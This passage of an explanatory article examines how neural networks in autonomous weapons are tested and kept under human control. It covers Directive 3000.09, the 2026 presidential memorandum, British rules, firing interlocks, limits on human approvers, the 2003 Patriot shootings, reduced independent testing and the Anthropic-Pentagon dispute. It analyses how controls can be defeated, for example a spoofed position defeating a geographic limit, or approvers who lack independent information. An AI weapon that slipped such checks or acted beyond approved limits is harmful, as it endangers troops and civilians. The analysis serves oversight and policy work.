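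The tasks for index 1 suit a neural network no better than DO-178C does, because neither the code nor the design explains the weights. If the team doesn't complete the tasks for an index, the standard that sets them assigns a default risk of high for index 1, serious for index 2 and medium for index 3.

Civil approval cannot be granted when evidence at level A is missing, whereas in military practice under 882E the decision goes to a more senior official. That official has no measured failure rate either, so their signature establishes who is responsible but adds no information about the network.

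By the rule of three, 3,000 representative trials without a wrong strike would support the label "remote" if each trial represented a weapon's whole life. The label "improbable" would require three million such trials. A programme couldn't run that many with live weapons. It could simulate them, but the usual doubts about the simulator would apply.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out US policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The directive covers both kinds, whether they use conventional software or neural networks.

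The Pentagon's policy bans neither kind. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters this when it was released and added that it doesn't cover early research. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle by firing at objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the testing requirements, which are in a separate section.

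Those requirements go further than a civil ODD. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". A manufacturer can measure how often fog occurs and include it in the test data at that rate, but it can't do this with decoys, because the enemy designs them after seeing the weapon. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator.

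The directive gives no number for "sufficient", but its definition of minimising failures requires engineers to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while keeping the weapon effective. The definition rules out meeting this requirement by "never engaging targets".

Its best-known phrase requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) has the same wording, and Scharre (2023), a specialist in autonomous weapons at a Washington think tank, thought a change would have been very significant. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who decides where and when to switch a weapon on has exercised some judgement, and the word "appropriate" leaves open whether that was enough.

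### Changing the weapon after the test

After a weapon's first operational tests, any change to it must go through verification and testing again to show that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers must look for new operating states and test each one. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

A weapon that adjusts its own weights in flight changes after its last test, so freezing the network is simpler for most designs. Retraining on the ground also counts as a change, but the weapon's operating states may not reveal much about it. A conventional missile has states such as searching, tracking and attacking, and retraining a network can leave all three in place while changing what the weapon attacks.

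The same directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy on new data to correct unintended behaviour. Suppose an enemy repaints its tanks, the old network stops recognising them, and the developers retrain it overnight. As after any retraining, the new network may misread vehicles that the old one got right. Automated testing tools, which the directive calls for wherever feasible, can rerun every stored case by morning, but they can't rerun the field trials.

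### The rewrite of 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and public accounts up to early December don't show that the department has issued it. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the rules.

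The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Nobody could test for robustness under a literal reading of this definition, because the possible unintended conditions are endless.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would protect its own troops and allies if a quick revision compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). The memorandum raises the opposite concern, that earlier rules slowed the adoption of AI while rivals kept fielding theirs. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a bill that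 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law.

### Test manuals and the British rules

The Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and the Pentagon's research and engineering branch published a guidebook on developmental testing in February 2025. Developmental tests check whether the design meets its specification, while operational tests check whether ordinary troops can use the weapon effectively in realistic conditions. A network needs both, since it can score well on stored images and still confuse a crew that doesn't know when to doubt its output.

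Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all defence AI, from office software to weapons, throughout its life. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. JSP 936 focuses on what could go wrong where people use the AI, whereas the American directive focuses on how autonomous a weapon is. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate for learned components.

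### Keeping the learned part away from the trigger

Designers can let the network fly the aircraft or recognise objects, and leave control of firing to simple, conventional parts. In the example, a circuit might arm the bomb only if an operator has sent a command, the aircraft is inside an area fixed before take-off, and the time is within a set period. The network has no connection to any of these checks. Engineers can trace each check to a requirement and test it on both sides of its limit.

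Such interlocks are a form of runtime assurance, and they share its main weakness. A geographic limit blocks all attacks outside the permitted area but doesn't prevent any inside it, because it doesn't distinguish a tank from an ambulance. It also depends on navigation, so a jammed or spoofed receiver could defeat it unless an independent source checks the position.

The safe response can also be unclear. For a bomber, it is usually not to release the bomb. But if an interlock stops a ship's anti-missile gun from firing in doubtful cases, a missile may get through and kill the crew. This is one reason the directive exempts such weapons, which fire at objects to defend people nearby and have an operator who can stop them.

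For some weapons, the only interlock is policy. Just Security points out that the services field certain weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", although the weapons could operate fully autonomously. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon beyond its approved category without specific approval. But an order can change quickly without any change to the hardware, and tests of the semi-autonomous mode would give little evidence about how the weapon behaves in fully autonomous mode.

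### Guided bombs that adapted in flight

In the 2000s, neural networks steered bombs in Boeing's tests of adaptive autopilots for the JDAM, a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. As on NASA's F-15, the adaptive part added corrections to a conventional autopilot. Boeing hoped to use one autopilot on bombs of different weights and shapes without redesigning it each time.

The published test drops succeeded, including those with bombs that differed from the one the basic autopilot was designed for, but there were too few to give a useful failure rate. The task was also an easy one for online adaptation, because a bomb falls for about a minute, the adaptation restarts with each bomb, and the conventional autopilot provides most of the control. The adaptive part didn't choose the target, so a fault could make the bomb miss but couldn't make it aim at something else. A miss can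 still kill people, so the hazard remains catastrophic in the tables even for a network that only controls flight.

### What a human approver adds

Requiring a person to approve each attack moves the network from category 1 to category 3, if the other safeguards are also in place. How much safer this requirement makes the weapon depends on what the person can see and how long they have to decide.

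Suppose a network marks 1,000 vehicles as hostile, but 20 of them are friendly. An operator who checks each one against a separate record of friendly positions might catch 18 of the 20 errors. An operator who sees only the image the network used and its "hostile" label might catch six. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an approver, like a runtime monitor, needs independent information. Approvers also reject some correct identifications. If they reject 5% of the 980 vehicles that are hostile, 49 enemy vehicles escape.

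Time also limits how much the approver can check. If each check takes ten seconds and ten missiles will arrive within 30 seconds, the operator can examine only three. The operator must either let the other seven through or approve engaging them without checking.

Software can also narrow the choice of targets before a person approves them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of programs that finds and proposes targets should itself count as a weapon system. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that aren't weapons, so if a network lists 50 targets and an officer approves each one, the missile is semi-autonomous and the network, the part most likely to be wrong, may fall outside the review.

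### The Patriot shootings

Operators of the US Patriot air defence system faced these problems in 2003, although the system contained no neural network. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software classified aircraft and missiles by rules about how they moved. The Tornado's descent matched the rules for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery appeared to be under attack.

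The British inquiry found that the rules were too broad for the threat in Iraq and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The operators had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. A human was in the loop but had no independent information that could have shown the classification to be wrong.

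Within days, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By later accounts, the system had displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The crew readied their launchers as a precaution, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared these cases with the amount of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. When real targets are this rare, a classifier that is right 99.99% of the time can be wrong in almost a third of its alarms. The same arithmetic applies to a network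 that looks for combatants among civilians.

Patriot's rules were deterministic, and as far as the inquiries established, the software applied them as written. The faults lay in the rules themselves, the missing identification and the crews' understanding of what the automatic mode would do. Software can therefore be repeatable without its operators being able to predict it. Investigators could at least read the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile and say which were too broad. With a neural network, they would have had to collect examples, retrain it and find out what else had changed.

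### Fewer independent testers

The directive relies on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office independent of the people who develop weapons. It approves test plans for major programmes, judges whether the tests were realistic, and decides when a changed weapon must be tested again. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called the functions he cut redundant and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. The duties in the directive stayed the same, so fewer people had to perform them as the number of AI projects grew.

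The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, looked at ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects in October 2026 and surveyed an official from each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the product after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is hard to add later because engineers have to design the weapon to record its sensor inputs. The office that teaches the department's guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

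Testing is also moving closer to the organisations that want the weapons. In September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command should start work by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the bodies to watch would be the office that coordinates investment in autonomy, for developmental testing, and a task force that also trains with and deploys the systems, for operational testing. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

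MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that, according to the project's leaders, competitions, exercises and combat will decide which systems survive. Combat is realistic and includes an adaptive enemy, which a test range lacks. But competitions reward hits, and a few dozen sorties can be enough to rank two drones without revealing that one of them attacks a friendly vehicle once in 500 sorties. If combat is the test, that fault will be discovered only after the drone strikes a friendly vehicle.

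### Delay as a risk

A memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 similarly requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is sound in principle, because soldiers can die while a defence against drones awaits approval.

The memo also forbids the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Retraining can change a network's weights without changing the hardware, the code or the stated purpose. If officials don't count new weights as a material change, they could field a different network on the evidence collected for the old one.

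### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force faces this question with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It has separated the mission software, which decides where to go and what to do, from the flight software, which keeps the aircraft under control. A government-owned standard interface connects the two. In early 2026, prototypes built by other companies flew with mission software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI.

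The separation lets the Air Force replace one supplier's agent without retesting the basic flight controls from scratch, much as the X-62A's fixed safety trips did, but evidence about the old agent doesn't carry over to the new one. Separate development can also leave gaps between the agent and the safeguards, as it probably did on the XQ-58A. The Air Force says people will decide when these aircraft use weapons, so the worst mistake the network can make on its own should be a collision or a crash, as long as the weapon interlocks work.

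### Is AI reliable enough for full autonomy?

In February 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, quarrelled publicly over this. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough and would endanger troops and civilians. It didn't rule out such weapons for the future. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use and held that a company shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. NSPM-11 later supported the Pentagon's position. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this order as aimed at suppliers that limit government use.

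The main argument for more autonomy is time pressure. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine says the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, which is compatible with the doctrine's statement about future war.

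Better reliability wouldn't satisfy every critic. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to ethical, legal and accountability concerns and to security risks. Even if a weapon never misread an image, it would still be unclear who is accountable for a death that no person decided on.

The two sides are partly discussing different machines when they disagree about reliability. Anthropic's objection concerns large general-purpose models, whose outputs can vary and whose possible inputs nobody can list. A defensive gun that fires at fast objects approaching a ship on the open sea could mistake few things for a missile, and its makers can test it against most of them. The makers of a drone that must pick out fighters in a town can't list everything it might mistake for a fighter. The enemy will also imitate civilians, and real targets may be as rare among the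 people in the drone's view as missiles were among the aircraft over Iraq.
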